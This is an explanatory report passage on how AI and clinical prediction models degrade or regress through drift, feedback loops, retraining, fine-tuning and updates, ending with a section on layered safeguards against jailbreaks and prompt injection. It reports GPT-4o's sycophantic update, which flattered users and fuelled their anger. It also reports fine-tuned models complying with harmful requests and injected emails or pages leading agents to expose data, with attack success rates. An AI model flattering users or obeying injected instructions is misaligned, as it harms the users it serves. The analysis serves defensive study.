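Unlike the Perth study, which tested only full retraining, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested only recalibration. It was also much larger, covering 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained three models on the 2013 cases to forecast death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then followed each model from 2014 to 2023, with and without updates.

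The procedure timed updates with a drift detector, which tracked the gap between forecasts and outcomes and raised an alarm only when calibration was getting worse. A statistical test was then used to select the smallest correction that would help. The options ranged from no change, through intercept and slope corrections, to a flexible curve. Over ten years, the procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

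Updating stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. It restored both for the readmission model, but the share of readmissions that the updated model caught fell below its starting level of 69%.

The fall in the readmission rate, from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, probably explains this. A model fitted in 2013 would tend to overestimate risk in later years and flag too many patients. Davis and colleagues kept the cutoff at 8.8%, so lowering the forecasts moved some patients below it. This produced fewer false alarms but more missed readmissions, and overall accuracy rose because most patients are never readmitted.

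The updates had mixed effects on fairness, which Davis and colleagues measured as gaps in performance between groups. The original pneumonia model lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. Accuracy gaps between women and men widened in all three original models. Updating returned the gap to about its original size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

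The pneumonia model also shows that a narrowing gap between groups can be misleading. The gap between men and women narrowed only because the model's calibration got worse for men while staying stable for women. Updating the model helped men more and reopened the gap. Men accounted for about ten in every eleven operations, so a detector applied to the whole population mostly detects changes in the model's performance for men. An organisation that wants to know how an update affects a smaller group has to measure that group separately.

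### How often models decline

A widely quoted figure suggests that nearly all models get worse with age. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found that performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments, training each model on one year of data and comparing its later error with its error when new.

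The 32 datasets behind the 91% figure are far from independent tests, since they cover delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics, and the weather in one city. All the models predicted quantities such as minutes or prices, and Vela and colleagues kept only those that started out fairly accurate. They also left out data with abrupt changes, and including it would have made decline look worse. The 91% counts slow declines along with sudden ones, so it doesn't show how severe the decline typically was.

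The individual cases in the study by Vela and colleagues are more informative than the total. Some models stayed accurate for years even though the data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler linear model did not degrade. They conclude that drift in the data should not by itself trigger retraining.

A model's performance does not always decline as the world changes. Scotland's health service has long used a score called SPARRA to forecast each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a model for the fourth version on data up to May 2014 and applied it at five dates up to May 2017. Its performance did not fall significantly. Patients' scores did become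 outdated if nobody recalculated them as people aged and fell ill. For this score, updating the model's inputs was more urgent than retraining it. The test ended before the pandemic, so it did not include a shock like the one in Perth.

### Fixed schedules and triggers

An organisation can retrain on fixed dates or when monitoring raises an alarm. Williams and colleagues tested only fixed schedules, and Davis and colleagues compared alarm-triggered retraining only with no retraining, so neither study shows which approach is better.

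Retraining on a fixed schedule is simple and needs no detector, but it misses changes that occur between the scheduled dates. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the pandemic, after which staff temporarily switched it off. A daily count of alerts would have revealed that change long before an annual retraining. In Perth, retraining every three months gave a larger average error than retraining every six, probably because of when the retraining dates fell relative to sudden changes.

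Retraining triggers depend on outcomes, which can be slow to arrive. The hospital knows within hours or days whether the Perth model's forecast was correct. Outcomes for the surgical models are known after 30 days, and for SPARRA after a year. Monthly retraining is subject to the same delay, since a model that predicts events over the next year can only be trained on patients first scored at least a year ago. The Perth result is therefore weak evidence of how often to retrain such a model.

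Small patient numbers add to the delay in detecting a change. Suppose a model's forecasts average 10%, the true rate rises to 12%, and the hospital treats 100 such patients a month. It would see 12 cases a month on average instead of 10, but chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about three. The excess would reach twice the normal chance variation only after about 900 patients, or nine months. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would reach that point in under a month.

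Making the detector more sensitive produces more false alarms. If a weekly test wrongly signals trouble 5% of the time, a sound model will trigger it two or three times a year. Monitoring inputs instead avoids the wait for outcomes, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that it may miss the drift that matters to patients. It can also raise false alarms, since Vela and colleagues' results show that inputs can drift while the model still performs well.

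Some developers plan to retrain a model both on a schedule and when its performance drops. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a laboratory tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. Its developers plan to retrain it every six months, and immediately if any of four performance measures misses its target. A new version would replace the old one only if it ranked recent cases at least as well.

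That last condition is a sensible safeguard, although a ranking test would not reveal poor calibration. The triggers are more doubtful, because the developers set the targets at the level of performance they had recently observed. If that is also the tool's normal level, chance alone will push each measure below its target about half the time. A trigger needs to be set somewhat below normal performance, and how far below depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a month of bad forecasts.

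### When a model changes its own training data

The model itself can also change the world it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. A medical forecast, however, is made so that someone will act on it. If the action prevents the predicted harm, the next model learns from records of a patient who looked ill and did well.

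A hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 patients a year with a particular warning sign of sepsis. Early treatment cuts their risk of septic shock from 50% to 10%. A model learns the 50% risk from old records and sends an alert whenever its forecast is above 30%, and staff treat every patient who triggers one. Each year the hospital retrains the model on the previous year's patients.

| Year | Forecast for these patients | Alert? | Cases of shock |
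|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | – | No | 500 |
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 500 |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 100 |

The year 2 model accurately summarizes the year 1 data, but it causes 400 extra cases of shock. Its 10% forecast was the risk for patients who had received an alert and early treatment, but the hospital read it as the risk without either. Pooling the old records with the new would raise the year 2 forecast to 30%, which is still too low and not above the cutoff.

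Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, repeated updates can make the score swing between two values, as here, or settle at a value that correctly predicts the risk after the intervention it prompts. A score that settles can still leave a patient undertreated. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% fully treated, at a clinic that matches the strength of treatment to the score. The score might settle at 30%, prompting a milder treatment that leaves the patient's actual risk at 30%. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, even though full treatment would have reduced the risk to 10%.

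Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, ran simulations with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They retrained a model that predicts death as if its alerts had already changed patients' treatment. When set to catch 90% of deaths, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining. The loss depended on how often clinicians were assumed to follow the alerts and how well the treatment was assumed to work, which hospitals usually don't know in advance.

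A model can also spoil the data for a different model. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built after a kidney injury model had been in use. Two models running at once reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. The simulations covered one kind of model in one setting, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems, but the mechanism should operate wherever forecasts change outcomes and those outcomes are then used in training. The effect is probably weak for bed forecasts like Perth's, because reserving a bed doesn't make a child less ill.

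Feedback distorts monitoring as well as retraining. In year 1 of the sepsis example, only 100 of the 1,000 patients with alerts went into shock, so 90% of the alerts look false. The true figure is 50%, because treatment prevented shock in another 400 patients. The model's success could therefore set off a performance trigger. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When a model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of harmful outcomes it appeared to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low.

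Forecasts can also make themselves come true, which makes monitoring falsely reassuring. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients whose forecast chance of survival is at least 10%. Transplant patients with a forecast of 9% don't get it, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model puts similar patients' chances at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds more generally that a model can do harm while keeping its measured performance, and that a worse ranking score after deployment may be a sign of benefit.

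### Training on patients the model did not influence

Ansari and colleagues explain that recording who received treatment and adding it to the model's inputs often doesn't solve the problem. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so unless the data capture everything that influenced the doctors, treatment itself can look like a cause of harm. Their method estimates how many bad outcomes treatment prevented, like the 400 missing cases of shock, and adds them back. In their simulations, this recovered the model's true performance. But the method needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, and no data can fully confirm the assumptions behind that estimate.

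Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients who get ordinary care without the score. The next model trains only on their data. If the sepsis hospital withheld alerts from 100 of its 1,000 patients with the warning sign, about 50 of them would go into shock instead of 10. That is 40 extra cases a year, compared with 400 in each year that the naively retrained model gives no alerts.

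A holdout deliberately withholds a useful warning from some patients, which is hard to defend, and Ansari and colleagues object that it becomes harder once the model is part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout confines the harm to a small group, while a biased score harms every patient whose risk it gets wrong. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm need grow only with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population 1,000 times as large bears about 100 times the harm. A holdout is therefore much easier to justify for a national score than for one used in a single ward.

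The team behind Scotland's score faced this problem with real patients. Family doctors could already see the third version while data for the fourth were being collected, so any patients they had helped would look lower-risk than they were. Liley and colleagues suggested showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This guards against underestimating a patient's risk and lets every patient have a score, though it makes ranking and calibration slightly worse. It also keeps a model last fitted in 2012 in use.

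## Updates that make a working system worse

A feedback loop takes at least one round of retraining to do harm, but an update can also make a system worse on the day it ships by breaking cases that used to work. This can happen even if the new version is better on average, and even if the model's weights have not changed.

### How a better average hides new errors

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An update fixes 50 of those errors and breaks 30 cases that the old version handled correctly. Errors fall from 100 to 80, so the developer can truthfully announce an improvement. But 80 outcomes have changed, and 30 of them have changed for the worse. Two rates describe this:

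rate of changed outcomes = (fixed + broken) / all cases = 80 / 1,000 = 8%

new-error rate = broken / cases the old version got right = 30 / 900 = 3.3%

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) defines the rate of changed outcomes more broadly, as the chance that two versions treat the same request differently. Its outcomes are types of action, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising a payment. The paper suggests using the rate to find requests that someone should inspect.

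The rate doesn't distinguish repairs from new errors, so 80 changes could be all one or all the other. It also misses changes in content. A support assistant that used to quote the right refund policy and now quotes the wrong one counts as having "answered" both times, so Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so comparing a version with itself would turn up some changes too.

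Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times and counted only changes too large to be random noise. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two small models from Meta, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. The newer model did better on 11.0% of questions but worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. Alibaba's Qwen 3 did worse in law than Qwen 2.5.

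Part of this is automatic, because a model that always gets a question right can only do worse on it. That can't explain why one family got worse at physics and the other at law. For Qwen, though, the number of questions it did worse on was within the range Cacioli found by shuffling the version labels, so that count is less reliable than the others.

Updates to other components also fix some cases and break others, but in very different proportions. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword search with newer search models and counted a question as served if a relevant passage appeared in the top ten results. Of 3,452 questions, a model called E5 served 1,422 that the keyword search had not, and failed to serve 63 that the keyword search had.

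| Update | Improved | Made worse | Improved for each one made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 11.0% | 10.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 1.2 |
| Keyword search to E5 | 41.2% | 1.8% | 22.6 |

The last column also gives each update's break-even point. The update in the worked example does net harm if new errors are, on average, more than 1.7 times as bad as old ones. This is quite possible, because people learn to work around a system's known failures but have no reason to check the cases it has always got right. The search upgrade would be worth having even if new errors were twenty times as bad as old ones.

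*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift between the two versions' probabilities, could predict which cases an update would break. Across six updates to small open models, no sign worked for every task and update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a good guide to which answers the update had broken, but only among questions the old model was known to have got right. Without that knowledge, which is usually missing in live use, it was only slightly better than chance.

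### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of a harmful update, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to a new version of its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this version came to be released.

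The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. In this stage of training, the model writes responses, and those that score highly on the reward signals become more likely. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

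The combined model generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because such trials at OpenAI rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training had pushed the model towards answers that please people in the moment, a trial based on those measures would probably approve it. Training and the trial could therefore miss the same problem, much as two models trained on the same records can. The offline tests didn't depend on user approval but weren't broad enough to catch sycophancy, whereas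 the expert testers did notice something.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Three changes to Claude Code

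An update can make a system worse even when the model isn't retrained. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model weights.

| Change | In effect | What checks showed before release |
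|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Slightly lower quality, much less delay |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Nothing, in code review, automated tests and staff use |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | No drop in several weeks of internal testing |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered it because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen, and told users about the change. The company's own tests had shown that lower effort made answers worse, but it misjudged the trade-off.

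Engineers introduced the bug while trying to save money. The service keeps a temporary copy of each conversation so that it does not have to process the whole text again at every turn. After an hour without activity that copy has expired, so the engineers decided to clear the model's old reasoning once at that point to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program cleared old reasoning on every later turn. Claude would continue a task while losing its record of why it had chosen each step, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose tools strangely.

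An instruction in the prompt limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in its final reply. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

These changes were hard to diagnose because each affected different users at different times. The lower effort setting affected everyone who kept the default, while the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. From 26 March to 7 April, both could affect the same person. The bug continued for three days after Anthropic restored the old effort setting, so continuing complaints would have made it seem that the setting wasn't the cause. The length limits arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, which gave users another plausible explanation. Two unrelated experiments also hid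 the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it, and finding its cause took more than a week.

Nobody has a good figure for the total damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks at one firm, while Anthropic's 3% is the effect of the length limits on one test. The two figures can't be compared, and neither covers all three changes together.

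Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes an earlier, similar case, in which three faults overlapped in the systems that serve its models. One fault began on 5 August by sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

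In both years, the first signal was complaints from users, which the company at first couldn't tell apart from the usual complaints. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests would be hard to detect with tests. Out of 500 test prompts, about four would go to the wrong server. If the model normally gets 80% of the prompts right, chance alone moves its score by about nine prompts from one run to the next. Anthropic also says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so tests that score only the final result miss them, and that privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

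One of the 2025 faults arose when engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause of an old problem and removed the temporary workaround for it. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users.

### Abilities lost in further training

Training can unintentionally remove some of a language model's abilities, because its skills share the same weights. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, adjusts those weights to suit the new examples. If the examples don't use a skill, the basic procedure doesn't penalise losing it. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

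Estimates of how much models forget vary widely. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning cut scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Before one model was trained on nutrition, it acknowledged 99.6% of queries that weren't about food; afterwards, it acknowledged 10.7%. By contrast, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found mostly low to moderate forgetting. It compared almost 30 widely used models with the versions they were trained from, question by question, and subtracted the changes that lucky guesses would produce. Larger models generally forgot less, and models trained on narrow data, such as code alone, tended to forget more.

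The training settings probably explain much of the gap. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) shows that fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported if developers choose settings to preserve existing abilities as well as to improve new ones. A developer who tunes only for the new task can still cause severe forgetting. Models can also forget when the training contains no new subject matter. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that were trained for a long time with reinforcement learning on a single fixed set of problems and lost solutions they had already learned. Mixing earlier examples back into the training reduced this forgetting.

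Sometimes a model that seems to have forgotten something has only changed how it answers. Harmon and colleagues saw models specialised in code answer a question about a US president and then add a program. The knowledge was still there, but software expecting a plain answer would have failed.

Updates can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 complied with 0.7% of such requests before fine-tuning, and with 34% to 59% after light fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding tasks. Fine-tuning on maths or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although maths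 problems badly weakened them in one model.

The fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It worked as well as before at the end of the user's request, but at the last step before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions that had become less safe. So the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. If so, a developer would need to repair the refusals, and teaching the model again what counts as harmful might achieve little.

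Their results also show that testing one run of a training recipe isn't enough to show that the recipe is safe. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random starting point changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A developer who tests one run and ships another from the same recipe may ship a less safe model than the one tested.

### What a proof can guarantee

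A mathematical bound can rule out some losses in performance before training starts. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start with a requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on the original task. They then search for a region around the model's current weights where every setting of the weights meets it. To check a region, they give each weight a range, work out the worst output that any combination in those ranges could produce, and widen the ranges as long as the worst case stays acceptable. A developer can then train on any data. If the new weights fall outside the region, the method moves them to a nearby point inside it.

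The guarantee holds for any new data, even data chosen by an attacker, but it depends on the sample used to check the original task. By one of the paper's formulas, a certificate based on 1,000 examples needs a margin of about 3.9 percentage points to hold with 95% confidence, so guaranteeing 90% requires a worst case of about 93.9% on the sample.

A certified minimum accuracy is an average, so a model can stay above 90% while fixing some errors and making new ones. The bound limits the overall error rate but doesn't protect any particular case. The calculation also becomes more conservative as networks get deeper, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can leave the early layers almost unable to change. Their tests used small image classifiers and classifiers built on language models, which are very different from a system like ChatGPT.

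Such a proof would not have helped with Claude Code, because its three changes were not to the model's weights. For GPT-4o, the proof would have needed a formal measure of sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

### Which release checks would have caught these faults

**Regression tests** rerun a fixed set of cases after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the set from core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents the model searches change. That rule would have covered the length limits in Claude Code, and a broader set of tests did find the drop once someone ran it. Catching the reasoning bug would have required a test that left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it for several turns. Few people would think of writing that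 test before they had seen the bug. Regression tests could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy only if OpenAI had already decided to measure sycophancy, as it now does.

Scoring each risk separately helps detect harmful updates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful advice made models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but a single overall score would have missed the change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that customers set a pass mark for each kind of risk and block any update that falls below any of them. In a small trial with 25 prompts, they found that database and login code stayed stable across Claude versions, while structured data output often broke. They chose their pass marks by intuition and say that nobody yet knows how to choose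 them well.

Tests also need enough cases. Suppose a change lowers a system's score from 80% to 77%. If each version attempts different tasks, each needs about 1,500 for the drop to be twice its standard error. If both attempt the same tasks, and the change breaks 5% and fixes 2%, about 300 are enough. Running each task only once loses some of this advantage. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, single runs missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were noise.

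**Gradual rollout** gives an update to a few users first. Anthropic did this in 2025, and OpenAI ran its small trial, so neither company's failure came from skipping this step. It works only if someone measures the right thing in the small group. It might have been more useful for diagnosis. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on the old version for each change, it could have compared the groups instead of trying to infer the cause from mixed complaints.

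**Observation periods** hold an update at one stage for a set time before it reaches more users. GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear within two days of wide use, so a pause of a few days while only a modest share of users had the update would probably have limited the harm, if staff had read conversations as well as ratings. The Claude Code bug ran for 15 days before Anthropic fixed it, and Anthropic might well have approved that update after a one-week pause. Anthropic has promised both observation periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

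**Version pinning** lets a customer stay on a named version of a model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends it because customers otherwise tend to learn of a bad update from their own users' complaints. But pinning keeps only the model constant. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 in Claude Code still got all three changes, while businesses that used the same model through Anthropic's programming interface, with their own software around it, got none. Even using the programming interface would not have helped in 2025, because the faults were in the servers.

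**Rollback** restores the previous version. It limits how long a fault lasts, but only once somebody has noticed the fault. In these incidents, noticing took longer than restoring, so faster detection would have saved more time than faster rollback. Easy rollback also lets a company act on suspicion. In September 2025, Anthropic withdrew one change from Sonnet 4 although it had failed to reproduce the fault in that model.

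Rolling back an update doesn't undo its effects, such as faulty code that a customer has already shipped. The problem is worse for agents that write their own memories and procedures as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to remove a bad lesson once an agent has copied it into other memories or passed it to other agents.

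AI code review may catch some faults earlier. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty change and the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one bug, in hindsight, with no count of false alarms.

### The cost of not updating

Each of these checks takes time, and the old version keeps making errors while they run. In the worked example, the old version makes 20 more errors than the update would have for every 1,000 cases handled during a delay. In the six updates that Sheng and Lu studied, average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points. On a set of 164 short programming problems, each of the five updates between comparable versions failed 10 to 17 problems that the old version had solved, so a firm that refused every update with new errors would have refused all five.

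The loss from delaying an update is larger when conditions are changing, as the Perth hospital's never-updated model showed. Delay is most dangerous when the update fixes a security vulnerability.

Keeping part of the old system alongside the new one can reduce new errors, but it can also lose some of the improvements. When Irankhah and Arif merged the keyword results with E5's and kept the best ten passages, broken questions fell from 63 to 12, but fixed questions also fell, from 1,422 to 1,009, so about eight fixes were lost for each new error avoided. Keeping both full lists avoided every new error and lost no fixes, but it might double the amount of text for the model that reads the passages. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model got some requests wrong that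 the new one would have answered correctly.

Customers of a hosted model can also stay on an old version only temporarily. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A firm that pins a version until the last day then has to adapt to the changes from several releases at once, by a deadline, and can't return to the old version. Testing each release as it appears leaves the firm fewer changes to search through when something breaks, and it can return to the old version while the provider still offers it.

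## Layered safeguards and security patches

Security patches are urgent because attackers may be looking for the same flaw. The rate of accidents depends on ordinary use, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs, learns from each failed attempt and can keep trying.

In the earlier example of two models that share hard cases, both models were wrong at once on 1.26% of all cases but on 25% of the hard ones. An attacker who can recognise hard cases will send only those, so good results on typical cases are weak evidence of security.

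### How three layers can act like one

Layered safeguards, also called defence in depth, are protections placed in sequence so that an attack must pass all of them. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get through (10% × 10% × 10%). But if the same attempts defeat all three, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere between layers that fail independently and layers that all fail together. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attempts when tested alone, but 1% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three share. If the layers otherwise fail independently, 1.07% of attempts pass all three, about eleven times the 0.1% that would pass with no shared weakness.

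Repeated attempts raise the total. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How the layers fail | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Weakness shared for 1% of attempts | 1.07% | 10% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| Always together | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

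The formula treats every attempt as an independent random draw. An attacker who sends the same text to the same filter a hundred times would be less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and one who learns from failures would be more likely to. Once someone finds the shared weakness, they can use it every time until the developer fixes it.

Limiting the number of attempts is therefore a safeguard in itself. If each failed attempt in the middle row had a one in two chance of getting the attacker's account suspended, the attacker would have about a 2% chance of succeeding before suspension, compared with 66% with a hundred tries. Such limits do little against someone who has many accounts or can rehearse on their own copy of the system.

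### What filters achieve, and what they cost

AI developers usually combine several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters to screen its inputs and outputs. They also use permissions to limit which files, tools and accounts the model can use, and they monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act through tools, adds sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments that prevent a program from affecting anything outside them.

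The layers have to deal with two problems, misuse and prompt injection. In misuse, the user wants forbidden help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for an innocent user, such as an email or a web page. Qi and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose private data without the user clicking anything.

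*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested input and output filters on Anthropic's Claude with 10,000 machine-written attempts to obtain forbidden information. With only the model's own training to block them, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Adding the filters cut this to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance, and the system used 23.7% more computing power.

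Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. Within days, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels. This is consistent with the 4.4% measured on a fixed list of attacks, because persistent people who choose their own attacks are a harder test.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a more efficient design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A light filter screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that uses more computation. This design needed a fortieth of the computation that their baseline filters did, and the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be about 500 wrongly refused. The drop in computation removes one of the better reasons for not using filters.

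False refusals also accumulate across layers. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block up to 3%. A new layer that shares the old layers' weaknesses but blocks different harmless requests therefore adds false refusals and little protection.

Many published success rates for defences are too optimistic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of the twelve, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer has to finalise a defence before releasing it, while an attacker can study it first and then choose a method. Good results against older attacks are therefore limited evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

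Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reported prompt injection tests on a model that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without special protections and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test, and still called that a meaningful risk. If a browser agent met ten hostile pages and the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 70% at the 11.2% rate and about 10% at the 1% rate.

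### A patch tells attackers where to look

Filters and models run on ordinary software, which has flaws. A patch fixes a flaw but also reveals it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Defenders then need to install the patch before attackers use it to work out how to exploit the flaw.

A researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber found a way for a stranger to take control of a standard site running WordPress, a program for building websites. According to Pantheon's *The AI Exploitation Era*, the search took an AI model about ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. WordPress released a fix on 17 July 2026, and many sites installed it automatically, but Searchlight Cyber reports that millions of others remained vulnerable. CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026) dates the first confirmed attacks to three days after the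 patch.

*Our Experience with the wp2shell Exploit*, by the software maker BerryPress, reports that after the flaw became public, the company found an unrecognised administrator account on its own site, malicious files disguised as ordinary plugins, and hidden ways to run commands on the server. Installing the patch at that point would have fixed the original flaw without removing the intruder's new means of access.

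Pantheon sells website hosting and CybelAngel sells security services, so both have an interest in alarming readers. But even at a hundred times the cost, the search would have been cheap for a criminal group. Defenders can buy the same search, but they must then write, test and distribute a fix.

Developers of hosted AI models can change a filter for every customer at once, but a developer that has released a model's weights for download can't recall the copies.

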